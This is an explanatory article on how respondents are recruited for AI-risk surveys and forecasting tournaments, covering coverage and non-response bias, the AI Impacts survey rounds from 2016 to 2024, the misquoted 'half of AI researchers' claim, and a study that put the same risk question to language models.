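# How experts are recruited for AI risk surveys and forecasting tournaments, and how recruitment affects the results

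## How the choice of respondents shapes an expert estimate

Many widely quoted estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. Researchers ask a group of people how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size, and publish the group's median or mean. There are no past cases to check such a figure against, so its credibility depends largely on who answered.

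Different groups of respondents can give very different estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest in which participants also exchanged arguments and earned rewards for persuasive ones. The AI experts gave a median estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions in earlier tournaments, gave a median of 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to close the gap.

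Summarizing the first figure as "Experts put the risk at 3%" leaves out who the experts were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as experts in various domains relevant to existential risk. According to a footnote in the tournament's full report, which a reader quotes beneath that announcement, two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The same report states that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. EA is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes reducing extinction risk. Karger and colleagues call the two groups "specialists" and "generalists", which are perhaps safer terms.

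Other researchers define an AI expert quite differently. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. The survey is part of the series by the research group AI Impacts that produced the familiar 5% and 10% medians. They caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence how AI develops. This matters for a question about extinction because the answer depends both on what future systems can do and on how governments, companies and armies behave. A machine-learning researcher, a specialist in catastrophic risk and a practised forecaster each know part of the subject. Short-run accuracy has not settled whom to prefer either. The Forecasting Research Institute's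 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on 38 of the tournament's questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### From a population to a published number

Survey methodologists describe producing a published figure as a series of steps, each of which can introduce a different error. The target population is the group whose opinions a study is meant to describe, such as all AI researchers. The sampling frame is the list or route through which the survey team finds people to invite, such as everyone with a paper at six venues in one year. The team invites everyone in the frame or a sample of them. Some invitees respond, some respondents skip questions, and the team combines the remaining answers into a single number.

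Coverage error arises at the first step, when the sampling frame omits people who belong to the target population or includes people who do not. A survey of doctors can start from a medical register, but nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so researchers must first define the term and then find a list that roughly fits the definition. A frame of conference authors includes the doctoral student with one co-authored paper and omits the senior engineer whose employer publishes nothing. Omitting the engineer is an error if the target population is "people who build advanced AI", but not if it is "people who publish at AI conferences".

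Unit non-response means not taking the survey at all, and item non-response means skipping a question within it. Answers can also be missing because some participants were never asked the question. Grace and colleagues gave many questions to random subsets of their participants to keep the survey short, so 1,714 people contributed to one forecast of when machines will outperform humans at every task, and only 774 to a closely related forecast about occupations. Leaving people out at random does not bias the results, but respondents skipping questions they find uncomfortable or baffling may.

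The response rate is the share of people reached who answered, though studies define the denominator differently. Suppose a team sends 10,000 e-mails, 1,000 bounce, and 1,260 people complete the questionnaire. The rate is 12.6% of all addresses or 14% of those that didn't bounce. A team that also counts half-finished questionnaires will report a higher figure. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), the American Association for Public Opinion Research has published standard definitions since the late 1990s to reduce these inconsistencies.

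Question wording is a source of error separate from recruitment. Grace and colleagues asked half of their participants for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Participants were divided at random, so recruitment cannot explain that difference. By contrast, in the comparison between experts and superforecasters, both groups answered the same questions but were recruited differently.

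### Four kinds of frame, and what they reveal about the people who did not answer

Researchers who recruit from a publication list have the most information about the people they invite. They have a name and a paper for every invitee, and can usually look up the employer, country, seniority and research topic of those who never replied. They can therefore calculate a response rate and check whether, for example, senior academics replied less often than students. They don't know the opinions of the majority who didn't reply, unless some of them have expressed a view elsewhere, such as by signing a public letter.

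Event participants are a second source of respondents. If the organisers share their registration list, a survey team can use it much like a list of publications. Often the team instead hands out a form in the room or posts a link for attendees, and then it knows at most how many people attended. Attendees are also self-selected by their interest in the subject. For example, a workshop on the long-term future of AI will draw people who already think the topic deserves attention.

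Researchers who recruit through personal or professional networks invite people they know or know of. In snowball sampling, participants name further participants, who may name others in turn. The researchers may know a good deal about each person they invite, and the response rate can be high because an invitation from an acquaintance is harder to ignore. This suits a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous ones. The organisers need people who will return for each round. However, these methods can miss experts outside the network. If people mostly know others who share their outlook, each wave of nominations adds more people with that outlook, and even a 90% response rate among those invited gives no information about the experts nobody named.

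In an open call, people nominate themselves through an open form or advertisement. The researchers do not know how many suitable people saw the call, so they cannot state a response rate. Someone missing from the data may never have heard of the study, or may have read the advertisement and ignored it. *Undercoverage and nonresponse in web surveys* states formally that without a sampling frame, researchers cannot separate the first problem, coverage error, from the second, non-response error.

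Open participation can also let organised groups sway the result. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, describes a Dutch book prize decided by a public online vote in 2005. Of the more than 90,000 people who voted, 72% chose a new Bible translation that was not among the nominated titles, after Bible societies and Christian media had campaigned for it without breaking any rules. A study that lets anyone apply and then checks applicants' credentials has some protection against this, but it can check only the people who applied.

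When a study has several rounds, the organisers can compare the first answers of people who later dropped out with those of people who stayed, which a single questionnaire does not allow. The comparison leaves out anyone who declined to take part at all.

### The size of the bias

Non-response bias is the gap between the respondents' answers and those of everyone invited. For a mean, one standard formula is

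$$\text{bias} = (1 - r)\,(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N),$$

where $r$ is the response rate, $\bar{y}_R$ the mean answer of the respondents and $\bar{y}_N$ the mean answer that the non-respondents would have given. It follows from the fact that the mean of all invitees is $r\,\bar{y}_R + (1-r)\,\bar{y}_N$; subtract this from $\bar{y}_R$ and the formula remains. Coverage bias has the same shape. Bethlehem multiplies the share of the target population that lies outside the frame by the difference in means between the people inside it and the people outside.

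The second formula starts from individuals. Give each person $k$ a response propensity $\rho_k$, the probability that this person answers if invited, and write $Y_k$ for the answer. People with a high propensity turn up in the data more often, so the expected mean of the respondents is an average of the $Y_k$ with the propensities as weights. Bethlehem shows that the bias is then approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\rho, Y)}{\bar{\rho}} = \frac{R_{\rho Y}\, S_\rho\, S_Y}{\bar{\rho}},$$

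with $\bar{\rho}$ the mean propensity, $R_{\rho Y}$ the correlation between propensity and answer, and $S_\rho$ and $S_Y$ their standard deviations. If willingness to answer has no correlation with the answer, the numerator is zero and so is the bias, however few people respond. Where a correlation does exist, a low mean propensity magnifies its effect.

In a hypothetical survey, 20% of the AI researchers invited would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and the other 80% would put it at 2%. The mean across everyone invited is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6%. If 30% of the more worried group respond but only 10% of the others do, worried respondents make up 6% of all invitees and other respondents 8%, for an overall response rate of 14%. The respondents' mean is then (6 × 30 + 8 × 2) / 14 = 14.0%, nearly double the mean across everyone invited.

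Both formulas give the difference of 6.4 percentage points. The non-respondents would have averaged about 6.6%, and 0.86 × (14.0 − 6.56) is 6.4. The covariance between response propensity and answer is 0.896, and dividing it by 0.14 also gives 6.4. The median is still 2%, because worried people make up only 43% of the respondents.

Other response patterns in the same population lead to very different results:

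| Worried fifth responds at | Others respond at | Overall response rate | Respondents' mean | Bias in the mean (points) | Respondents' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 14.0% | +6.4 | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.6% | 0 | 2% |
| 10% | 30% | 26% | 4.2% | −3.4 | 2% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 18.8% | +11.2 | 30% |

In the table, only the case with the lowest response rate has an unbiased mean. A 5% rate still reduces precision, because fewer answers mean more random noise. With 2,000 invitations and 100 replies, the standard error of the mean would be about 1.1 points. A larger sample reduces this noise but not bias, so a survey of thousands can have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

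The highest response rate, 26%, comes with a mean that is too low, because unworried people were more likely to respond. Selective response can bias the mean in either direction. People who fear AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about its dangers than people who find the fear silly. But sceptics may also be keen to register their dissent, or some worried researchers may see no use in another survey.

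In the last row, the worried fifth is more willing to respond than in the first, as might happen if a reminder stressed the dangers of AI. The response rate rises from 14% to 20%, and the bias grows from 6.4 to 11.2 points. The median also jumps from 2% to 30%. With these proportions, it stays at 2% until worried people are more than four times as likely to respond as the others.

Experts' answers are spread across a range, so uneven response rates usually shift the median gradually. Suppose that everyone above the true median is twice as likely to respond as everyone below it. Two thirds of the respondents then come from the upper half, and the middle respondent sits at the 62.5th percentile of the invitees. How far this moves the published median depends on how the answers are distributed near the middle. Because people favor round numbers, a large block of them may answer 5%. If the 50th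 and 62.5th percentiles both fall within that block, the median stays at 5%. If the block ends just above the 50th percentile, the median may jump to 10%. Every high answer raises the mean, so the mean is more easily distorted than the median when a few very worried people are eager to take part.

### What a low response rate is evidence of

The response rate limits how large the bias can be. Bethlehem gives the maximum as $S_Y\sqrt{1/\bar{\rho} - 1}$, where $S_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $\bar{\rho}$ is the mean probability of responding. At a response rate of 70%, which he cites as typical for Statistics Netherlands, the bias cannot exceed 0.65 standard deviations. He compares this with 21minuten.nl, an open web survey that about 170,000 people completed within six weeks in 2006. Those participants were only 1.3% of the 12.8 million Dutch adults, so the maximum bias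 was 8.61 standard deviations, about 13 times as high, despite the large number of participants. The 5% survey in the table has a maximum of 4.4 standard deviations, although its actual bias is zero.

The response rate has been a poor guide to bias where researchers could measure it. Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialised studies and found very little correlation between non-response rates and their measures of bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), an article by Frauke Kreuter, Roger Tourangeau and more than a dozen other survey methodologists, calls non-response rates "poor indicators" of non-response error, and adds that the field has taught itself and the public to treat them as marks of quality.

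Individual cases in the National Research Council's chapter give mixed evidence on how much nonresponse biases a survey. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a slower, more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons, and the other seven differed by between 4 and 8 percentage points. This is only partly reassuring, since the comparison would not reveal a bias that both surveys shared. In Belgium, a health survey had a response rate of 61.4%, higher than most surveys of AI researchers achieve, but its estimate of poor health was 19% lower than the census figure.

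The closest parallel to AI risk surveys is a study of volunteering by Abraham and colleagues, also described in the chapter. It found that Americans who volunteer answer surveys at higher rates than those who do not. As response rates fell over the years, volunteers probably became increasingly over-represented, which would hide any decline in volunteering. Surveys of AI researchers may have a similar problem, since concern about the technology may be a reason to respond. According to the Pew Research Center, low response rates substantially bias poll results on volunteering but not on partisanship or religious affiliation. So a survey of AI researchers could be accurate about when a milestone will arrive and badly wrong about extinction, or the reverse.

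Self-selection does not always ruin an estimate. Before the 2006 Dutch election, three polls drawn from web panels missed the parties' results by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats in a 150-seat parliament. One of them gave the Socialist Party 32 seats when it won 25. A probability sample with face-to-face interviews did much better, with an average error of 0.36 seats. The web polls still got the overall result roughly right. Their organisers had weighted the answers to match known features of the electorate, and could compare their estimates with the actual vote a day later. Surveys of AI experts can't be checked this way, because there will be no vote of all AI experts.

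Weighting gives more influence to groups that responded too rarely. It removes bias only if, within each group, those who answered resemble those who did not. A team with a publication list can weight by country or seniority to correct for, say, too few replies from one region, but this does not help if worried researchers tend to respond more than unworried colleagues of the same age in the same country. Abraham and colleagues encountered this problem when volunteers were over-represented within each demographic group and the standard adjustments failed.

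Researchers can test for non-response bias more directly by sending a random sample of non-respondents a much shorter questionnaire with a stronger incentive, although this helps only if most of them answer. They can also compare people who replied at once with people who needed several reminders, but this assumes that reluctant respondents resemble those who never replied, which may not be true. American federal agencies must analyse non-response bias when they expect fewer than 80% of a sample to respond, or fewer than 70% to answer a given item. Under this rule, a low response rate is a reason to investigate, and every useful form of investigation needs some information about non-respondents. Researchers who recruited from a list of names can look for that information, but those who recruited by open call cannot identify the people who did not respond.

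## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in four rounds: 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace leads the project and has run every round. In the third, she and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors. Because the team recruits from lists of published authors, outsiders can tell fairly precisely which part of the AI field the 5% and 10% medians describe.

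### How AI Impacts finds and invites researchers

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so the list starts from conference programmes. In 2016 and 2022 the team used two conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 it added a third machine-learning conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace places NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the top tier and AAAI and IJCAI slightly below it.

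The team then lists the people who published at the chosen venues in a single year, which was 2023 for the 2024 round, and searches for their e-mail addresses. In 2023 it invited everyone whose address it could find, around 20,000 people. Authors whose addresses it can't find are left out of the survey.

In 2023 the team announced the survey in advance, wrote to each remaining author individually, sent many reminders and offered $50 for taking part. In 2022, reminders had raised AI Impacts' reply rate from 8–9% to about 17%. Grace estimates that the payments cost about $100,000. That is a lot for a 15-minute questionnaire, but the money gives people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to reply.

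The team also keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 e-mail described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks, so that people could not easily accept or decline because of their views on extinction. But it named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, and researchers concerned about AI risk may still have been keener to reply.

| Round | Venues | People or addresses contacted | Respondents | Response rate | Headline risk figure |
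|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 1,600 | 352 | 21% | 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | about 17% | 5% or 10% median for extinction or disempowerment, depending on wording |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066, of which 1,607 failed | 2,778 | 15% | 5% median and 16% mean for extinction or disempowerment |
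| 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom the team analysed 1,580 | 10% | 10% median and 18% mean for extinction or disempowerment |

The 15% response rate for 2023 excludes failed addresses. The 2,778 respondents were 15% of the remaining 18,459 addresses and 13.8% of all 20,066. The rate also counts everyone who answered at least one question, while about 14% reached the end of the survey.

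Grace defends these rates as ordinary for a survey of this kind. She cites Hamilton (2003), which analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This fairly answers the charge that AI Impacts ran its survey carelessly, but it doesn't show that the results are unbiased, since the other surveys in Hamilton's analysis may have been biased too.

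### The people invited by mistake in 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 were left for the analysis after it removed people it had invited in error. AI Impacts gives the same final number in its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

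The 472 people removed made up 23% of everyone who replied. Removing them corrected a coverage error, but the published response rate and risk estimates therefore describe different groups. The 10% response rate is 2,052 divided by 19,874, and both numbers include people invited by mistake. Dividing the 1,580 remaining respondents by 19,874 gives 8%, which is too low because the denominator still includes people who were invited by mistake and didn't reply.

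The true rate among genuine authors depends on how willing the wrongly invited people were to reply:

| Wrongly invited people compared with genuine authors | Response rate among genuine authors | Implied number of wrong invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to reply | 12.7% | about 7,400 |
| Equally likely to reply | 10.3% | about 4,600 |
| Twice as likely to reply | 9.1% | about 2,600 |

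Someone who receives an invitation meant for a namesake will probably ignore it, so the first row is more plausible. Even so, 12.7% is below the 2023 response rate of 13.8%, which was calculated from all addresses. The mistaken invitations therefore probably don't explain the fall in the response rate since 2023.

The removals are awkward for AI Impacts because of a comparison Grace made in the FAQ. She preferred her method to that of a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), partly because they had apparently excluded 20% of their completed questionnaires. A year later her own team published a round that excluded a larger share, though for a clear reason.

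### Whom the author lists cover

Each author on the list receives one invitation, and every answer counts equally. A doctoral student who ran the experiments for a single paper has the same influence on the median as the head of a large laboratory. Grace and colleagues found that respondents had spent a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. Equal weighting makes sense for describing the people who publish AI research, but it is less suitable for a journalist reporting what "leading AI scientists" believe, because the leaders are a small minority of any year's authors.

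The six venues publish mainly technical work. AAAI and IJCAI accept a wider range of topics than the others, but most people who study the governance, ethics or social effects of AI publish elsewhere, for example in law reviews or at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Surveying these people too could move the results either way, because some governance specialists work on catastrophic risk full time, while some ethicists regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that AI already causes.

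The expansion from two venues to six is a rough test of how much the choice of venues matters. If authors at NeurIPS and ICML held unusual views, the answers should have changed when the team added thousands of people from elsewhere. Grace and colleagues found that the wider list had no notable effect on opinion, and the answers to the extinction questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023. However, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. More than a year passed between the rounds, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new venues from that of changes in opinion. All six venues also attract broadly the same profession, so the test gives little indication of how adding lawyers, economists or security specialists would affect the results.

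Staff of frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI systems, are a more troublesome omission. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 round believes these staff are probably under-represented because their employers have published less and less at the venues on the list. The problem has probably grown since 2016, so a change in results between rounds may partly reflect a change in who publishes at those venues.

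How much this could shift the estimate depends on the target population. Suppose that frontier-company staff make up 10% of all AI researchers and that none of them appear in the 2024 sample, whose mean risk estimate across all question versions was 18.2%. The full mean would be 21.4% if the missing staff averaged 50%, and 16.6% if they averaged 2%. Neither error would change how people interpret the survey. But if the target population is the people who build frontier systems, the sampling frame omits nearly all of them, and the survey provides almost no evidence about their views.

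In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found them through its own contacts rather than from author lists, and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Their answers are well above the usual survey median, but the interviews cannot fill the gap in the author lists, because nobody knows what a typical employee of these companies would have said.

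### Random question versions and the extinction results

In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents about extreme outcomes twice. Respondents first assumed that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans will one day exist, and divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

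In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause this outcome. In the second, they estimate the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause it. The third adds a 100-year time limit to the general version. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

| Version | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
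| Loss of control | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | not asked | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

The 655 people who answered the 100-year version in 2023 are a random quarter of the sample, and the others answered a different version. The three counts add up to 2,637, which is 95% of the respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and the most-skipped question was answered by 90%. Critics have concluded from counts like these that most respondents refused to answer, but AI Impacts points out that this misreads the survey's design.

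In both years, respondents randomly assigned the question about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be the more likely outcome. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. Since both groups came from the same pool of people, the difference between the 5% and 10% medians that year came from the wording alone.

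The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. For the general version in 2023, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, against 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, even though the first category ought to include the second. The first figure may be lower because respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes.

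The phrase "extinction or disempowerment" also combines two outcomes in one probability, so readers cannot tell how much of it belongs to each. A respondent might think it quite likely that humans will permanently lose power to machines but very unlikely that everybody will die. Grace accepts in the FAQ that summaries such as "risk of extinction" can mislead for this reason, and says that some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction.

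### How 162 answers became the view of half of all AI researchers

In 2023, talks and articles about AI spread the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, presented it in their talk *The AI Dilemma*. The figure comes from the loss-of-control version of the question in the 2022 round, where the median answer was 10%. This means that at least half of the 162 people who answered gave 10% or more.

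The 162 people who answered the question were 22% of the 738 respondents and just under 4% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted. The small number, which sceptics criticised, is the less serious flaw. The 162 were a random subset of the respondents, so the share of them who gave at least 10% should be within about 8 percentage points of what it would have been if all 738 had answered. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, four times as many people answered it, and the median was again 10%.

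Generalizing from the respondents to "AI researchers" is riskier. In 2022 the team contacted only authors from two conferences, and more than four in five of them never replied. The respondents who saw this wording were chosen at random, so their 162 answers can represent the other respondents. But the respondents were not a random sample of the people contacted, or of AI researchers in general. A careful version of the claim would have been that about half of the responding NeurIPS and ICML authors who saw this wording gave 10% or more.

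The quoted figure was also the higher of two. The 149 people who received the general version of the question gave a median of 5%, although that version covered more ways for the outcome to happen. The phrase "go extinct" leaves out permanent disempowerment, which the question included as an alternative. Each simplification makes the result sound more alarming or more representative than it was.

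A similar sentence would be closer to the truth today. Portfolio reports that, across all three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave it at least 25%. These respondents still came from a list of authors, and they were a smaller share of those invited than in 2022.

### The rise from 5% to 10%

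For the general version, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubled median doesn't by itself show that researchers became twice as worried within about fourteen months.

The median moved so far because many respondents were already close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The highest share must belong to the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%, so between 41% and 50% gave at least 10% on the general version. Fewer than one respondent in ten had to move from 5% to 10% for the median to double.

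Across all three versions, the mean was about 16.6% in 2023 and 18.2% in 2024. If the 2024 answers were as spread out as the earlier ones, this difference is about twice its standard error, which suggests a modest real increase among respondents but isn't enough to be sure. The mix of respondents also changed between the rounds. The response rate fell by about a third, the team removed nearly a quarter of those who replied, and frontier companies had been publishing less. Any of these could shift the average by a point or two even if no researcher changed their mind.

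This change is small compared with others between rounds. The second round ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The third took place in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), after the release of GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. Between those rounds, the forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and by the 2024 round it had reached 2042. The extinction medians did not change between 2022 and 2023. If the publicity had drawn in many newly worried respondents, those medians would probably have risen, though the 2022 samples were small enough to hide a modest change.

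Respondents' concerns about specific scenarios have also been fairly stable, and false information is a more common concern than extinction. AI Impacts asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% of those asked said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. In 2024 the figures were 83% and 77%. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, because a harm can be concerning if it is likely or if it would be disastrous, and the question does not separate the two.

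### The same question put to language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general version of the AI Impacts question. Each model gave a probability, a range and a short explanation, and Kauk repeated every query five times. The median probability was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%.

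The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, and from 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who answered the same version in 2023. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates. For a typical model, the predicted figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher on average.

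This recruitment is close to ideal. Kauk started from the full catalogue of a platform that gives access to models from many companies, selected the general-purpose ones by written criteria, and received valid answers to 96.7% of the queries. No survey of human experts comes close to this. But the 241 answers are far from independent, because the developers trained their models on overlapping text and often with similar methods. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect this training data, including published polls of experts, as well as the choices developers made when shaping the models' behaviour. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations.

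The models' release dates narrow down which polls they could be repeating. Half of the models came out by early March 2026, about six months before AI Impacts published the 10% median from its 2024 round, so those models can hardly have learned the figure from that publication. They could have learned from older results that had already circulated widely, including the 5% median for the general version of the question and the 10% from the 162 answers of 2022. Kauk suggests testing this directly by withholding published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether its answer changes.

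## Whether concerned researchers were more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys

At least 79% of the people AI Impacts contacted in each round did not respond. Researchers who fear AI may have been more willing than their colleagues to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future. If so, the published medians and means are higher than they would have been if everyone invited had answered. Critics and defenders of the survey have only indirect evidence about whether this happened.

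A researcher's opinions may affect whether they open the survey, begin it after seeing the first pages, or give up partway through. AI Impacts has good evidence that few people left after opening the survey. Most non-respondents never opened it, and the evidence about them is much weaker.

### What the invitation gave away

The vague wording of the invitation should reduce selection by opinion, but it isn't evidence of how much remains. AI Impacts thinks that invitees could learn little from the organisers' names and the links to earlier rounds. The abstract of the 2016 paper does not mention extinction, and the page of 2022 results mentions it only some way down. In the 2024 round, only four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. However, most people who recognise an organiser have no reason to write it down.

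People who work on AI safety often knew about the survey. Some wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited, and Grace accepts that this community is probably over-represented. Her best evidence that recognizing AI Impacts matters little comes from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts was then almost unknown and the response rate was higher, yet the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, the same as in 2023. The same comparison can't be made for the extinction-or-disempowerment question, which the team did not ask in 2016.

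In 2022 Grace also sent the survey under different logos and affiliations, using combinations of the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts, and sometimes no name at all. MIRI is the most interesting because it is known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Each combination of logos drew a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute.

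Grace says this was "not a careful scientific experiment". She sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the e-mail at the same time, and concentrated on versions that seemed promising. It takes about 12,000 invitations per version to reliably distinguish an 8% response rate from a 9% one, and the whole 2022 round contacted about 4,300 people. She would probably have noticed if a logo doubled the response rate, but not if it raised the rate by a tenth.

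Even a much larger trial could miss the bias if it only counted replies. A MIRI logo might attract some worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics, which would change the opinions in the sample but leave the response rate at 8%. To detect this, the team would have to compare the risk estimates from respondents who saw each logo.

### People who opened the questionnaire

In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. To test how much the missing answers could matter, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% quit and the least concerned 5% of those who stayed skipped the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The median for everyone who started would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

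Dropout could have biased the 2022 results much more. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper that only 536 of that year's 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey. If everyone who dropped out had been less concerned than everyone who finished, the median for all 738 would be at about the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers. The widely quoted 10% figure for loss of control comes from this round, so its best support is the matching result from 2023, when few people dropped out.

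AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which would be some 490 people in 2023. They could see three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. On the general version of the extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If all 490 had stayed and given answers below 10%, that share would have been 40%.

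Grace also argues that if questions about extinction put off unconcerned researchers, many of them should have left on reaching those questions, but hardly any did. Half of the respondents had already answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. The low drop-out is decent evidence that the topic doesn't put off many people who have started the survey. However, someone halfway through will get $50 for finishing, and may put up with questions that would have stopped them from starting.

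### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) compared 406 respondents to the 2016 survey with a random sample of 399 non-respondents, using data from academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. (The paper's headline count of respondents is 352.) The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. They conclude that these characteristics cannot have caused a large bias, but that unmeasured ones might have.

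Grace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. This time some groups differed noticeably from the overall response rate:

| Group | Response relative to the overall rate | Risk answers among those who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as academics |
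| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | Seniority made little difference to the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
| People who studied in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for Europe and North America |

These differences can't have changed the headline figures much, because women made up only about one in ten of the researchers sampled. If women's mean risk estimate differed from men's by 10 percentage points, weighting the responses to match women's share of the researchers sampled would change the overall mean by about a third of a percentage point. The 66% figure is also imprecise, since it is based on a few dozen women in each sample.

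The result for Asia suggests that the survey slightly understates concern. Researchers there responded less often than average but gave higher risk estimates, so giving their answers more weight to correct for this would raise the overall estimate.

The comparison cannot detect selection by opinion within a group, the same problem that defeated demographic adjustments in the American surveys of volunteering.

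### Respondents with little interest in the subject

The survey also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", for which the questionnaire gave the example of having a particular interest in the topic. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety, since nearly all of them would choose that answer.

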